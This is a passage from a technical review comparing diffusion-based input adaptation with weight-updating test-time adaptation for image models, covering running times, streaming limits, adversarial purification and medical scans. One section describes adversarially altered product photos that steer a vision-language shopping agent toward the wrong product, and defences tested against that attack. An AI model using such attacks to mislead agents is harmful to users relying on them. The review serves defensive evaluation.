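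It is less clear which approach is better on the harder streams. Tent dates from 2020, and its collapse on single images or sorted classes is little evidence against methods designed to withstand such conditions. SAR, for instance, filters out images whose gradients are noisy, and it works better on single images when the network uses a batch-independent normalisation. A fair test would compare SAR and DeYO with DDA, SDA and Decorruptor on Gao and colleagues' joint stream, with single images and sorted classes. For now, the clear advantage of input adaptation on such streams is that a bad run of images can't damage later predictions.

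For the large shifts where general editors do well, such as night driving, it is less clear whether editing the image is better than updating the weights. Jadon and colleagues leave test-time adaptation methods out of their experiments on the grounds that TTM uses nothing from the target domain beyond the current image. This is a reason to treat Tent separately, but not MEMO or DDA, which also use only the current image. Tent would still be a useful baseline, because anyone deciding whether to run an editor on every frame would want to know how much of TTM's large gain at night they could get by re-estimating normalisation, which takes very little extra computation.

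### What the second model brings

Input adaptation adds a second network, often much larger than the task model. DDA's diffusion model was trained only on ImageNet, so it adds computation and memory but no new kind of data. Oh and colleagues measured about 2.3 gigabytes of memory for a ResNet-50 alone and 2.7 gigabytes with EATA. DDA's generator adds 10.3 gigabytes, and Decorruptor's adds about 5.

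Decorruptor also has a data advantage because it starts from Stable Diffusion, which was trained on LAION, a collection of about five billion web images. Oh and colleagues give this as one reason it copes with new domains. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion for about two days on eight A40 processors, plus 24 processor-hours for the faster version. TTM relies on even larger editors. Tent and EATA lead on shuffled streams even though they have none of this extra data or training.

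Tent has an advantage of its own, because it learns from every image in the stream, while DDA uses only one at a time. MEMO also uses one image at a time, so the fairest comparison in terms of test data is between MEMO and DDA, and DDA performs better. That comparison is not the fairest in terms of computation.

The resources needed for a second network could instead go toward a better classifier. ConvNeXt-T is about the size of a ResNet-50 and scores 39.3% on the damaged images with no adaptation, almost ten points more than a ResNet-50 with DDA. Decorruptor's training also relies on artificial damage from PIXMIX, which was designed for training classifiers and could be used for that instead. In a partial test of this by Oh and colleagues, Decorruptor still raised the accuracy of a classifier already trained with PIXMIX, while DDA lowered it by 1.1 points on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered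 photographs that classifiers often get wrong. The benefits of a robust classifier and a good editor can therefore add up, but improving the classifier first takes fewer resources.

### Running times

The running times below come from three groups. Gao and colleagues used a GeForce RTX 2080 Ti, Oh and colleagues used an L40, and Jadon and colleagues used the four data-centre processors at the end of the table. Accuracy is for a ResNet-50 at the most severe level of ImageNet-C. TTM's editors have no accuracy figure because Jadon and colleagues tested them on other datasets.

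| Method | Hardware | Seconds per image | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMO | RTX 2080 Ti | 0.7 | 24.7 |
| DiffPure | RTX 2080 Ti | 31.7 | 16.8 |
| DDA | RTX 2080 Ti | 13.5 | 29.7 |
| DDA with a faster sampler (DEIS) | RTX 2080 Ti | 2.4 | 27.0 |
| No adaptation | L40 | 0.004 | 18.7 |
| MEMO | L40 | 0.41 | 24.7 |
| DiffPure | L40 | 27.3 | 16.8 |
| DDA | L40 | 19.5 | 29.7 |
| Decorruptor, one 20-step edit | L40 | 0.42 | 30.5 |
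| Decorruptor, one 1-step edit | L40 | 0.05 | 26.8 |
| Decorruptor, four 1-step edits | L40 | 0.08 | 32.6 |
| Decorruptor, four 4-step edits | L40 | 0.14 | 32.8 |
| Decorruptor, eight 4-step edits | L40 | 0.25 | 34.2 |
| TTM, Qwen-Image-Edit-2509 | A100 | 90.5 | – |
| TTM, FLUX.2 Klein Base 9B, four steps | A100 | 7.3 | – |
| TTM, FLUX.2 Klein 4B | A100 | 2 | – |
| TTM, FLUX.2 Klein 4B | H100 | 0.9 | – |
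| TTM, FLUX.2 Klein 4B | H200 | 0.8 | – |
| TTM, FLUX.2 Klein 4B | B200 | 0.4 | – |

EATA and SAR take about 0.05 seconds per image in Oh and colleagues' measurements, roughly a third of the time for four 4-step edits.

Only figures from the same group are directly comparable. DDA took longer on the L40 than on the RTX 2080 Ti, even though the L40 is a much newer card and MEMO ran faster on it, so the two groups probably used different software or settings. Oh and colleagues' claim that Decorruptor is about 100 times faster than DDA relies on their own slow measurement of DDA. Still, Decorruptor's time of 0.14 seconds is much faster than the 13.5 seconds Gao and colleagues reported for DDA.

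The faster sampler makes DDA more than five times as fast but loses 2.7 of its 11 points of improvement. Decorruptor's one-step edits are a better tradeoff, since four of them take 0.08 seconds and score only 0.2 points lower than four 4-step edits. Averaging several quick edits seems to matter more than the quality of each edit.

TTM's running time depends heavily on the choice of editor. Qwen takes 90.5 seconds per image, so editing the 30,000 images of ImageNet-R would take about a month on one A100. Jadon and colleagues used a compressed version with eight steps for that test. FLUX.2 Klein 4B is about 45 times faster than the full Qwen model, with broadly similar segmentation scores. Jadon and colleagues describe the smaller editors as nearly real-time, but that is generous for driving, because a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels more than five metres in the 0.4 seconds an edit takes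 on a B200. That time excludes running the segmentation network, and a B200 would be difficult to put in a car.

Video is harder still. Decorruptor took about ten seconds to edit a three-second clip, and DDA took nearly 20 minutes.

### When the stream does not wait

The usual tests let a method take as long as it likes, and the next image arrives only once it has finished. Alfarra and colleagues replaced this with a stream of constant speed. If the stream delivers $r$ images per second and method $g$ processes $R(g)$, the method is slower by a factor of

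$$C(g)=\left\lceil \frac{r}{R(g)}\right\rceil .$$

A method that takes $C$ times as long as the interval between inputs can adapt only to every $C$-th input. For the inputs in between, the most recently adapted model makes the prediction. In the main tests, inputs arrive as fast as the unadapted classifier can process them. The measured values of $C$ are 1 for AdaBN, which replaces the batch normalisation statistics, 3 for Tent, 54 for MEMO and 810 for DDA.

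Missed inputs hurt the two approaches very differently. Tent's updates stay in the weights, so two of every three batches get no update of their own but still benefit from the earlier ones. Its accuracy fell only from 42.7% to 38.4%. DDA leaves nothing behind, and the "most recently adapted model" is the original one. If $A_0$ is the accuracy without adaptation and $A_G$ the accuracy with it, an episodic method should average

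$$A_0+\frac{A_G-A_0}{C}.$$

With Gao and colleagues' figures for the ResNet-50, that is $18.7+11.0/810$, a gain of about 0.01 points. MEMO would gain about 0.1 points.

Slow weight-updating methods also lose accuracy. SAR fell from 43.8% to 36.6%, and CoTTA fell from 38.5% to 32.0%, below re-estimated batch normalisation. But SHOT, an older and simpler method, improved slightly from 40.1% to 40.9% and moved ahead of both SAR and Tent.

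Whether this protocol is realistic depends on the application. *Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) objects that the protocol measures time in units of the model's own speed, while real limits come from outside the model, such as a camera's frame rate or a user's patience. The protocol also assumes that a second model runs in parallel, uses no extra resources and handles every missed input. Its rounding up is crude, because if a new batch arrives every 100 milliseconds, a method that needs 101 milliseconds loses as many batches as one that needs 200.

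Their own version sets deadlines in milliseconds and uses a single model, so a missed input gets no prediction at all. The method's utility is

$$U=\alpha\,\bar a,$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of inputs that it processes and $\bar a$ its accuracy on them. If the unadapted model can keep up with the stream, adaptation is worthwhile only when $\bar a>A_0/\alpha$.

DDA with a ResNet-50 must therefore process at least $18.7/29.7=63\%$ of the images to break even. At 13.5 seconds per image, it can do so only if images arrive at least 8.5 seconds apart. With ConvNeXt-B, which gains less from DDA, it must process at least 92%, so images must arrive at least 12.5 seconds apart. Decorruptor with four 1-step edits would break even at about 22 images per second on an L40. This measure is strict for video, where neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene and a missed one may not matter much. Even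 DDA is fast enough for a scanner that produces an image every few minutes.

Sreeram and colleagues also consider users who become impatient gradually and devices with a fixed computation budget, such as a drone with a limited battery. They tested nine methods on the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C under 16 time constraints. CMF, the method that won most often without time limits, lost in 211 of the 240 cases, and its utility was on average 15% below the winner's. None of the nine methods adapts the input, so the results can't show whether adapting the input is better than updating the weights. They do show that, even within one family of methods, accuracy without a time limit is a poor guide to performance with one.

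They conclude that a practical method should spend more computation on harder inputs, limit the delay, and be useful even if interrupted early. Some input adaptation methods partly fit this description. DSI stops as soon as the classifier is confident enough, so easy images need less computation. Decorruptor could start from the prediction on the original image and average in new edits for as long as time allows. Its accuracy rises with the number of edits, so interrupting it would lose some accuracy but keep part of the benefit.

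A fixed compute budget favours weight updating more strongly. Tent can stop adapting when the budget runs out and keep the adapted weights. DDA has to repeat its computation for every image, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge, so any images that arrive after the budget runs out get no adaptation.

### Combining the two

Since DDA is strong on noise and Tent on most other damage, it makes sense to combine them. The simplest way is to run them separately and average their predictions. Oh and colleagues did this with Decorruptor's edits and a classifier that Tent updates as usual, based on entropy. The edited image affects only the final prediction. Accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 43.0% to 45.5% for Tent, and from 48.6% to 49.5% for DeYO. With four quick edits instead of one 20-step edit, they report 51.6% for DeYO.

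On video, adding Decorruptor to ViTTA raised average accuracy from 78.3% to 81.4%. As expected, most of the gain came from noise, where accuracy on one kind rose from 45.8% to 64.2%, while accuracy on defocus blur fell from 70.8% to 65.7%.

D-TAPE, the method in *Turn Down the Noise*, goes further and lets the generated images influence the weights. Raman and colleagues keep two copies of the classifier. One, the teacher, produces labels for the test images, and the other, the student, learns to match them. The teacher's weights then move a very small way toward the student's, which keeps single mistakes from having much effect. CoTTA works in a similar way, but D-TAPE also uses the adapted image $G(x)$, made with a variant of DDA. Writing $f_T$ for the teacher and $f$ for whichever copy is making the prediction, the rule is

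$$\hat y=\begin{cases}f(x) & \text{if } \max_c f_T(x)_c>\max_c f_T(G(x))_c,\\[2pt] \tfrac12\big(f(x)+f_T(G(x))\big) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If the teacher is more confident about the original image, the method ignores the adapted one. Otherwise it averages the two.

On CIFAR-10-C this lowered the error from CoTTA's 16.2% to 14.5%. About half of the improvement came from the three kinds of noise, and on fog and contrast the difference was only 0.2 points. Raman and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell test images from undamaged ones. Adaptation made the noisy images much harder for the classifier to distinguish, but it made the fog and contrast images very slightly easier.

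D-TAPE needs both the confidence check and the averaging. Without either, the error was 23.7%, worse than Tent's 20.3%, and the error on contrast corruption rose from 10.6% to 41.2%. A bad adapted image does more harm in D-TAPE than in DDA, because the model learns from it and the error affects later predictions. D-TAPE also requires all the computation of image generation, with 1,000 denoising steps for every image, even though CIFAR-10 images are tiny.

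*Diffusion-TTA* (2023) also updates the classifier's weights, but it uses a diffusion model's error in predicting added noise as the signal. It doesn't alter the input image, so the diffusion model can't erase or invent an object. But the error varies with the random noise added, so each update needs several runs of a large network to estimate it reliably.

A generator can also check a label before the model learns from it. A diffusion model redraws the test image to match a text description of the class the classifier predicted. If the classifier gives the redrawn image the same label, the system treats the label as reliable and uses both images for the update. This check suits streams whose domain keeps changing, where a few wrong labels can gradually make the model less accurate. But the generator's prompt already contains the predicted class, so a convincing picture of the wrong class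 would pass. The check is informative only if the redrawn image stays close enough to the test image that a wrong description produces a visibly poor result.

### Which to use when

Weight updating is the better choice when many images share the same shift, arrive in mixed order and there is little time to process each one, as with a traffic camera in morning fog. For networks with batch normalisation, re-estimating the statistics takes almost no extra computation and is worth trying first, provided that each batch comes from one set of conditions. Tent or EATA can improve results further, but the operator should watch for collapse and keep the original weights ready to restore. A sudden drop in the variety of predicted classes can be a sign of collapse, though it could also mean that the scene has become less varied.

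Input adaptation is preferable when images arrive one at a time from unrelated conditions, as when strangers upload photographs to a shared service. Updating the weights on one user's dark photograph may harm the prediction on the next user's foggy one. Input adaptation may also be the only option when the classifier is accessible only through its predictions. The choice also depends on the kind of damage. For grainy sensor noise, generation beats every weight-updating method in the table above, but for fog and blur, a source-trained diffusion model with a low-pass filter is a poor choice even if there is plenty of time to run it.

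Averaging an updated classifier's predictions on the original and edited images has given the best ImageNet-C results among the methods here when there is a long stream of test images and computation to spare. It is also safer than training on the edited images. Operators who know roughly how much noise to expect could avoid most of the computation by running the generator only on noisy images.

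## Does it protect against deliberate attack?

An attacker looks for the change that a particular classifier handles worst, whereas fog and sensor noise do not depend on the classifier. One of the classifiers in *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) correctly labelled 95.2% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 76.3% of images with five kinds of natural corruption. It labelled none correctly under an attack that changed each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

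A simplified classifier shows how such a small change can have a large effect. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. Suppose the classifier adds them up, some with weight +1 and others with weight −1, and decides by the sign of the sum. If values run from −1 to 1, a change of 8/255 of that range is about 0.063. An attacker who moves every value in the harmful direction shifts the sum by 3,072 × 0.063, or about 193. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.34 is more than five times as large at each pixel, but it typically shifts the sum by only about 19, because the positive and negative changes mostly cancel.

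### Why purification began with attacks

Noise of that size corresponds to step 100 of 1,000 in the standard schedule. It hides the attacker's pattern at any single pixel and leaves most of the picture intact, so small perturbations seemed an ideal target for noising and denoising. The noise alone would not protect the simplified classifier, since 19 is much less than 193, so the denoiser also has to replace the attacked detail with generated detail. Another practical attraction is that a purifier needs no examples of attacks. Adversarial training, the usual defence, trains the classifier on attacked images, so its designers must choose an attack in advance.

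The idea is older than diffusion purifiers. Defense-GAN (2018) replaced each test image with the closest picture a generative adversarial network could produce, much like the later latent search for blood cells. PixelDefend (2018) used an autoregressive model, which predicts each pixel from earlier ones, to move pixels toward more probable values. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) lists PixelDefend at 95% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 9% on attacked ones.

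DiffPure's results in 2022 looked far better. Nie and colleagues assumed a white-box attacker, who knows the classifier, the diffusion model and all their settings, but not the random noise the defence will draw. They used AutoAttack, a standard collection of four attacks, and allowed each pixel value to change by at most 8/255. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) gives their original accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack as 70.64%. The best adversarially trained classifier of the same size in Lee and Kim's comparison scored 63.4% under AutoAttack.

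### What happened when the tests improved

Most white-box attacks use gradients, which indicate how the classifier's error would change if each pixel changed slightly. With a purifier in front of the classifier, the gradient has to pass through every denoising step, which can take more memory than a processor has, so evaluators used approximations. Lee and Kim compared several of these on the same defence. PGD, in the table, is a plain gradient attack that takes small steps.

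| Attack on DiffPure | Gradient through the purifier | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | Treats the purifier as if it left the image unchanged | 81.5 |
| PGD | Adjoint method, which relies on a numerical solver | 74.4 |
| AutoAttack | Exact, but for a shorter denoising chain | 63.6 |
| PGD | Exact, but for a shorter denoising chain | 46.8 |

With PGD, the better gradient alone lowered DiffPure's accuracy from 74.4% to 46.8%. GDMP, a related purifier with guidance, fell from a reported 75.6% under BPDA to 24.1%. The best adversarially trained classifier of the same size scored 66.0% under PGD, so DiffPure, which had appeared to be ahead, was well behind. On ImageNet, with changes limited to 4/255, DiffPure scored 38.7% and the best adversarially trained classifier 39.1%, though DiffPure did better on clean images, with 71.5% against 63.9%. *ADBM* (2024) also evaluates DiffPure with full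 gradients, which takes a lot of computation, and reports 45.8% for a chain of 100 denoising steps.

Long denoising chains led to overestimates of robustness because a poor approximation gives the attacker a poor direction for changing the image. The attack then fails even though a harmful change of the permitted size exists. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), BPDA's assumption works fairly well for JPEG compression, which leaves most images nearly unchanged, but less well for diffusion purifiers, which alter even clean images substantially.

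The defence's randomness also makes it harder to evaluate. It draws new noise on each run, so a change that fools one run may fail in the next. An evaluator has to average over many draws to find changes that work on most of them. Lee and Kim did this with PGD. They note that AutoAttack may not suit randomised defences, which is consistent with the gap of almost 17 points in the table.

Unpredictable noise still hinders an attacker, but this is a different kind of protection from removing the perturbation. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) separates the two effects by also giving the attacker the random noise. Under this test the purifiers showed little ability to remove perturbations, so most of their robustness must have come from randomness. The response maps in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* are consistent with this,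 since they show that purification rarely restored the clean image. The proof that noise draws clean and attacked images together is correct, but it seems to explain less of DiffPure's success than Nie and colleagues believed.

DiffBreak (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2025) uses smooth, broad perturbations that stay close to the statistics of natural images. Noise hides broad patterns much less well than fine ones, as with the brightened image discussed earlier. When Wesego and Rooshenas ran this attack on 64 CIFAR-10 images, in three trials, a version of DiffPure and single-step denoising both scored 0%. These perturbations don't stay within the 8/255 limit, so the result is not directly comparable with the 46.8%, but it does show that resistance to one kind of perturbation may not extend to another that people would also tolerate.

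### Guidance can restore the attack

Guidance keeps the content of the test image, but an attacked image also contains the perturbation. Lee and Kim tested GDMP with two measures of similarity to the input, squared pixel error and structural similarity.

| Guidance in GDMP | Clean images | BPDA | PGD with better gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7 | 75.2 | 38.4 |
| Squared pixel error | 90.0 | 75.6 | 24.1 |
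| Structural similarity | 93.8 | 74.0 | 6.9 |

The guidance that worked best on clean images worked worst under attack, but testing with BPDA showed almost none of this difference. DDA may have a similar weakness. Its low-pass filter should block most pixel-sized perturbations, but a broad perturbation would pass through, as fog does.

Self-ensembling creates another weakness because it averages in the prediction on the unpurified image. Suppose an attack makes the classifier give "wolf" 0.99 and "husky" 0.01 on the original. Even if purification works and the adapted image gets 0.05 for "wolf" and 0.90 for "husky", "wolf" still wins with an average of 0.52 to 0.455. An attacker can make the prediction on the original confidently wrong, whereas natural damage often leaves it uncertain.

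Adding a purifier can also weaken a strong classifier. In Lee and Kim's tests, an adversarially trained classifier scored 69.0% by itself and 58.2% with a diffusion purifier.

### More noise, or several noise levels

Two methods from 2026 try to hide the attack without losing the content. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *NADD*, add much more noise than DiffPure and then pull the denoising steps toward the target

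$$\bar x_0=x_0+r\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert},$$

where $x_0$ is the test image, $v$ a random direction and $r$ a random length between two fixed limits. The target is near the test image but not identical to it. The pull weakens during denoising and stops before the end, and the method can add fresh noise along the way.

The random displacement can't do much to keep the denoiser from rebuilding the perturbation, although Nguyen and colleagues intend it for that purpose. On CIFAR-10, the best upper limit for $r$ was between 0.4 and 1.0. A change of 8/255 in all 3,072 values has a length of at least 1.7, and a random direction in so many dimensions is almost at right angles to it. The target therefore still contains nearly the whole perturbation. Stopping the pull early seems to matter more, because robust accuracy was close to zero when the pull continued to the end.

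Nguyen and colleagues evaluated NADD on 512 images with PGD and AutoAttack, averaging over 20 random draws. Its diffusion model needs fewer than 38 steps, few enough to compute the full gradient. On CIFAR-10, it scored 59.5% under PGD, higher than the 55.8% for Lee and Kim's eight-round purifier but lower than the 66.0% for adversarial training. On ImageNet, it took about one second per image, and they claim it scored 44.23% under AutoAttack, about two points above the previous best.

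That record is doubtful, because the figures beside it for DiffPure, Lee and Kim's purifier and several adversarially trained classifiers are identical to Lee and Kim's results under PGD. On CIFAR-10, NADD scored 11.6 points higher under AutoAttack than under PGD, so a two-point lead could easily disappear if all the methods faced the same attack. Nguyen and colleagues leave attacks tailored to NADD's corrections to future work.

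Wesego and Rooshenas's method, TARO, improves the image over a series of small updates, 20 in most of their tests. For each update it denoises the current image from a low noise level, which gives a detailed estimate $u_f$, and from a higher one, which gives a smoother estimate $u_c$. It then moves the image toward

$$u_c+\gamma\,(u_f-u_c).$$

The smoother estimate should contain less of the attack than the detailed one, but also less of the object. At the usual setting, $\gamma=1.4$, the target lies beyond the detailed estimate and so exaggerates the difference between the two estimates.

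TARO scored 88.3% in the main CIFAR-10 test, but the attack used only an approximate gradient. When Wesego and Rooshenas ran AutoAttack with gradients through the whole procedure, accuracy was 71.1%. They used 128 images for this, so the figure is uncertain by about eight points either way, which is too little to explain the 17-point drop. PGD with full gradients might lower accuracy further, since AutoAttack was much weaker than PGD against DiffPure. A variant that adds a model trained on examples of attacks scored 87.5% in the full-gradient AutoAttack test, but someone has to generate suitable attacks first, which removes part of purification's main attraction.

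The paper also re-evaluates CLIPure, which likewise purifies by repeated optimisation. An earlier test measured accuracies of 91.1% and 88.0% for its two versions, but it left out part of how the purification itself responds to a change in the image. When this was included, both versions scored 0%. Wesego and Rooshenas caution that this doesn't mean all such purifiers are ineffective.

TARO raised average accuracy on the five natural corruptions from 76.3% to 89.1%. Most of the gain came from Gaussian noise, where accuracy rose from 45.6% to 92.0%. The test did not include fog, low contrast or blur.

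### Purifying what an AI agent reads

Classifier tests use small images with one main object. An AI agent that shops online reads a whole page, and one altered product photo may change what it buys. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested purifiers in front of an agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B, a language model that accepts images. The agent had to choose the requested product from five on a page. The attacker altered the photo of one wrong product by up to 64/255, a visible change that left the product recognisable, and designed some of the alterations to survive the compression and rescaling common on websites. Without a defence, the attack succeeded on 43 of 60 pages.

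The main purifier, Divide-and-Conquer (DC), adds more noise where the model's attention is focused than elsewhere. Lin and colleagues reduced its 200 denoising steps to four, which cut the time from 46 seconds to one with similar results. They compared it with transformations that need little computation and lose a similar amount of accuracy on pages that nobody has attacked. The last two columns give accuracy in percent.

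| Defence | Clean cost (points) | Attacker unaware of the defence | Attacker aware of the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DC, four steps | 3.0 | 87.5 | 57.5 |
| DC with stronger noise outside the region | 5.3 | 89.2 | 80.8 |
| Diffusion with one fixed noise level | 4.0 | 85.0 | 50.8 |
| JPEG compression, quality 60 | 3.0 | 40.0 | 8.3 |
| Gaussian noise | 3.4 | 39.6 | 12.1 |

Against the web-resistant alterations alone, DC kept 85.0%, while the low-compute transformations that lost as much accuracy on clean inputs kept at most 40.0%. The purifier's lead over JPEG stayed near 50 points when the attacker knew the defence, so it does not depend on secrecy. But the figures in the last column are upper bounds. When Lin and colleagues continued the attack on 20 pages, accuracy fell by another 15 points for the fixed-level purifier and 2.5 for DC.

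At equal accuracy on clean images, DC's attention region added no robustness, and neither did SSNI, which estimates a noise level for each input. SSNI's robustness was 56.7%, compared with 75.0% for a fixed noise level, because its estimator treated smooth perturbations as ordinary content. DSI, which accepts an image once the classifier is confident enough, may be even more vulnerable, because an attacker who makes the classifier confident in a wrong answer could get the image accepted at the lowest noise level.

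Resolution mattered more than the design of the purifier when the agent had to read text in photographs. Shrinking each photograph to 256 by 256 pixels, as many purifiers do, lowered the score on clean images by 35.7 points. Processing it in overlapping tiles at full resolution lowered the score by 4.0 points when the system took a vote over 20 purified copies, and by 10.8 points when it averaged the scores of four separate answers. The loss on clean images therefore also depends on how the system combines its random runs.

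### Attacks through other people's images

Weight updating lets an attacker submit images that harm the predictions on other people's images, which episodic input adaptation prevents. Wu and colleagues highlighted this risk at the ICML conference in 2023. The attack is possible because batch normalisation pools statistics across the batch, which is also how heavily damaged images can spoil the predictions on mildly damaged ones. If the attacker supplies 10% of a batch, with a mean of 10 for a feature that otherwise has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, rescaling can shrink the spread of the ordinary images' responses to less than a third of normal.

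If a method only re-estimates statistics for each batch, the harm from an attack ends with that batch. Tent and D-TAPE also change learned weights, so the harm can last until somebody resets the model. With DDA, an attacker can affect only the images they submit or alter.

Input adaptation gives attackers another network to target, the generator. Many systems use publicly available diffusion models, so an attacker can study the same generator. DSI does more denoising runs on images that leave the classifier uncertain, so an attacker could also submit many such images to slow the service for everyone. The evaluations above cover purifiers built on diffusion models and provide little evidence about general editors that follow text instructions.

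### What a credible robustness figure includes

A measured robust accuracy is an upper limit, because a better attack can always lower it. Certified methods such as the one by Carlini and colleagues instead prove that no perturbation below a stated size can change the answer, but the proof covers only that kind of perturbation. For a measured figure, readers need to know:

- the type and maximum size of the perturbation, and whether the test included smooth, broad ones
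- what the attacker knew about the classifier, the purifier and any averaging of predictions
- whether the gradient covered the whole system, or which approximation replaced it
- how many random draws the attacker and the defence each used
- whether more computation or a larger perturbation lowered accuracy further
- the number of images, with the resulting uncertainty
- accuracy on clean images with exactly the same settings
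- the results of adversarial training and of cheap transformations under equally strong attacks

Repeating the attack with larger perturbations can reveal a flawed test. A larger limit allows every change the smaller one did, so accuracy shouldn't rise. If it does, or if it stays high when the attacker can change the image almost without limit, the attack is probably missing harmful changes.

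## Does it work on medical scans, robots and 3D data?

Most tests of input adaptation use photographs of everyday objects or streets, and almost unlimited training data for these is available online. CT scans, ultrasound images and laser scans are much scarcer, so researchers often have to train a generator on the source data alone, sometimes only a few hundred images. Different mistakes also matter in these applications, because a detail of a few pixels can decide a diagnosis, and a robot may knock something over before anyone has looked at the adapted image.

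### Segmenting medical scans

Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods*, compared 20 methods on seven kinds of medical image. For each kind, they trained a U-Net, a standard segmentation network, on one collection and tested it on another from different hospitals or equipment. The differences between training and test images are real, unlike the artificial damage in ImageNet-C.

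Their main measure is the Dice score,

$$\mathrm{Dice}=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN},$$

which resembles IoU but is more lenient: an IoU of 50% corresponds to a Dice score of 67%. They also report HD95, the distance between the predicted and true outlines after ignoring the worst 5% of points. Lower is better.

One of the 20 methods, RSA, uses a diffusion model to redraw each test image in the style of the source domain. The table compares its Dice scores, in percent, with those of Tent and of SFDA-FSM, which ranked first most often. The brain tumour scores are averages over three tumour regions.

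| Images | Source and target | No adaptation | RSA | Tent | SFDA-FSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumours, MRI | 1,350 and 60 cases | 59.5 | 60.6 | 64.8 | 62.7 |
| Liver, CT | 131 and 20 cases | 66.0 | 69.7 | 69.2 | 77.8 |
| Eye, fundus photographs | 454 and 290 images | 89.5 | 89.8 | 90.2 | 93.2 |
| Thyroid nodules, ultrasound | 2,879 and 637 images | 48.1 | 48.8 | 55.5 | 83.3 |
| Bowel tissue, microscope | 14,015 and 2,208 patches | 80.3 | 78.1 | 78.9 | 87.1 |
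| Skin lesions, dermatoscope | 2,000 and 200 images | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.6 | 92.6 |
| Lungs, chest X-ray | 662 and 138 images | 90.9 | 91.8 | 93.3 | 96.6 |

RSA improved five of the seven scores, but its average gain was only 0.6 points. Tent gained 2.5 points on average and beat RSA on everything except the liver scans. RSA also made the outlines less accurate in three cases, including ultrasound, where HD95 (a measure of boundary error) rose from 62.8 to 71.2.

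Yu, Jiang and colleagues conclude that "input-level" methods are the most stable group across the different kinds of image. This is weak evidence for diffusion, because the group's lead depends heavily on SFDA-FSM. The other four methods in the group average slightly below the unadapted network on bowel tissue and skin lesions. Judging by the titles of their original papers, two of these four don't adapt the input, since one adjusts the learning rate for model updates and the other is a form of active learning, in which an expert labels selected images.

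SFDA-FSM changes an image's style without a diffusion model. A Fourier transform splits an image into waves, each with an amplitude $A$ (its strength) and a phase $\varphi$ (its position). The method replaces the amplitudes of the broadest waves with source-like ones. In outline,

$$x'=\mathcal F^{-1}\Big[\big(M A_s+(1-M)A_t\big)\,e^{i\varphi_t}\Big],$$

where $s$ marks source-like values, $t$ marks those of the test image, and $M$ is 1 for the broadest waves and 0 for the rest. DDA does roughly the opposite, since it preserves the broad layout and lets the diffusion model redraw the detail. Scanners often differ in overall brightness and contrast, while a diagnosis may depend on fine detail, so SFDA-FSM's choice seems better suited to medicine.

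But its scores are surprisingly high. On ultrasound it reached 83.3%, while the U-Net scored only 72.2% on held-out images from its own source domain. Restyling alone shouldn't make a network do much better than it does on familiar images, unless the target images are easier. The method may also have changed the network as well as the images. "SFDA" stands for source-free domain adaptation, which normally means retraining on the unlabelled target images.

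The benchmark's text also contradicts its tables in places. It reports that SFDA-FSM's HD95 on ultrasound worsened by 83%, but the table shows an 83% improvement, from 62.8 to 10.7.

### Artefacts, cost and small findings

Yu, Jiang and colleagues report that generative methods are slow and need a lot of computation, particularly for 3D scans, though they give no running times. They also warn of artefacts. In ultrasound, speckle and shadows already blur the edge of a nodule, and strong restyling can cut off part of the nodule or extend it. RSA's results fit this explanation.

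3D scans add the problem of consistency. Generators and segmentation networks usually process large scans in blocks, and two blocks redrawn separately may not match where they meet. The same liver could come out brighter on one side of the seam, and the network might then draw a false boundary there. According to Yu, Jiang and colleagues, aligning appearance was not enough to keep the blocks consistent in MRI and CT. Their test may be somewhat unfair to RSA, which was designed for 2D images and extended to 3D for the benchmark.

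Dice scores are also insensitive to small findings. If a lung covers 20,000 pixels and the predicted outline misses a 100-pixel nodule at its edge, the Dice score is still 99.7%. A generator could therefore erase many such nodules without noticeably changing the benchmark score, even though a nodule may be the reason the X-ray was taken.

### Diagnosing skin lesions

In *Diffusion Model Driven Test-Time Image Adaptation for Robust Skin Lesion Classification*, Hu, Yan and colleagues (2024) applied DDA's approach to diagnosis. They trained a diffusion model on skin images and used the same low-pass guidance. Their method keeps the more confident of the predictions on the original and adapted images, instead of averaging the two.

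They built two test sets by adding 14 kinds of artificial damage to skin images, each at five levels of severity. ISIC2019-C covers eight diagnoses and contains images taken with a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin. Dermnet-C covers 23 conditions and contains ordinary camera photos. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Test and classifier | Undamaged | No adaptation | DDA | Hu and colleagues |
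|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC2019-C, ResNet-50 | 66.5 | 55.3 | 56.2 | 56.7 |
| ISIC2019-C, Swin-T | 71.2 | 64.1 | 65.3 | 66.0 |
| ISIC2019-C, ConvNeXt-T | 73.3 | 66.4 | 67.4 | 68.1 |
| Dermnet-C, ResNet-50 | 39.9 | 19.6 | 28.7 | 31.6 |
| Dermnet-C, Swin-T | 42.8 | 22.8 | 31.5 | 37.6 |
| Dermnet-C, ConvNeXt-T | 46.4 | 38.7 | 41.5 | 43.3 |

On ISIC2019-C, the method recovers at most about a quarter of the lost accuracy. DDA's scores are identical to those of a variant in which Hu and colleagues averaged the two predictions, so both methods probably used the same adapted images. If so, the whole difference of 0.5 to 0.8 points comes from choosing the more confident prediction rather than averaging.

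The results by type of damage resemble those on ImageNet. With a Swin-T at the highest severity, accuracy rose from 61.5% to 70.4% on pixelated images and by about four to five points on each kind of noise. It fell slightly on five of the 14 types, including changed brightness and JPEG compression. On the noise corruptions, the full method reached 63.4%, compared with 31.8% for plain noising and denoising without guidance.

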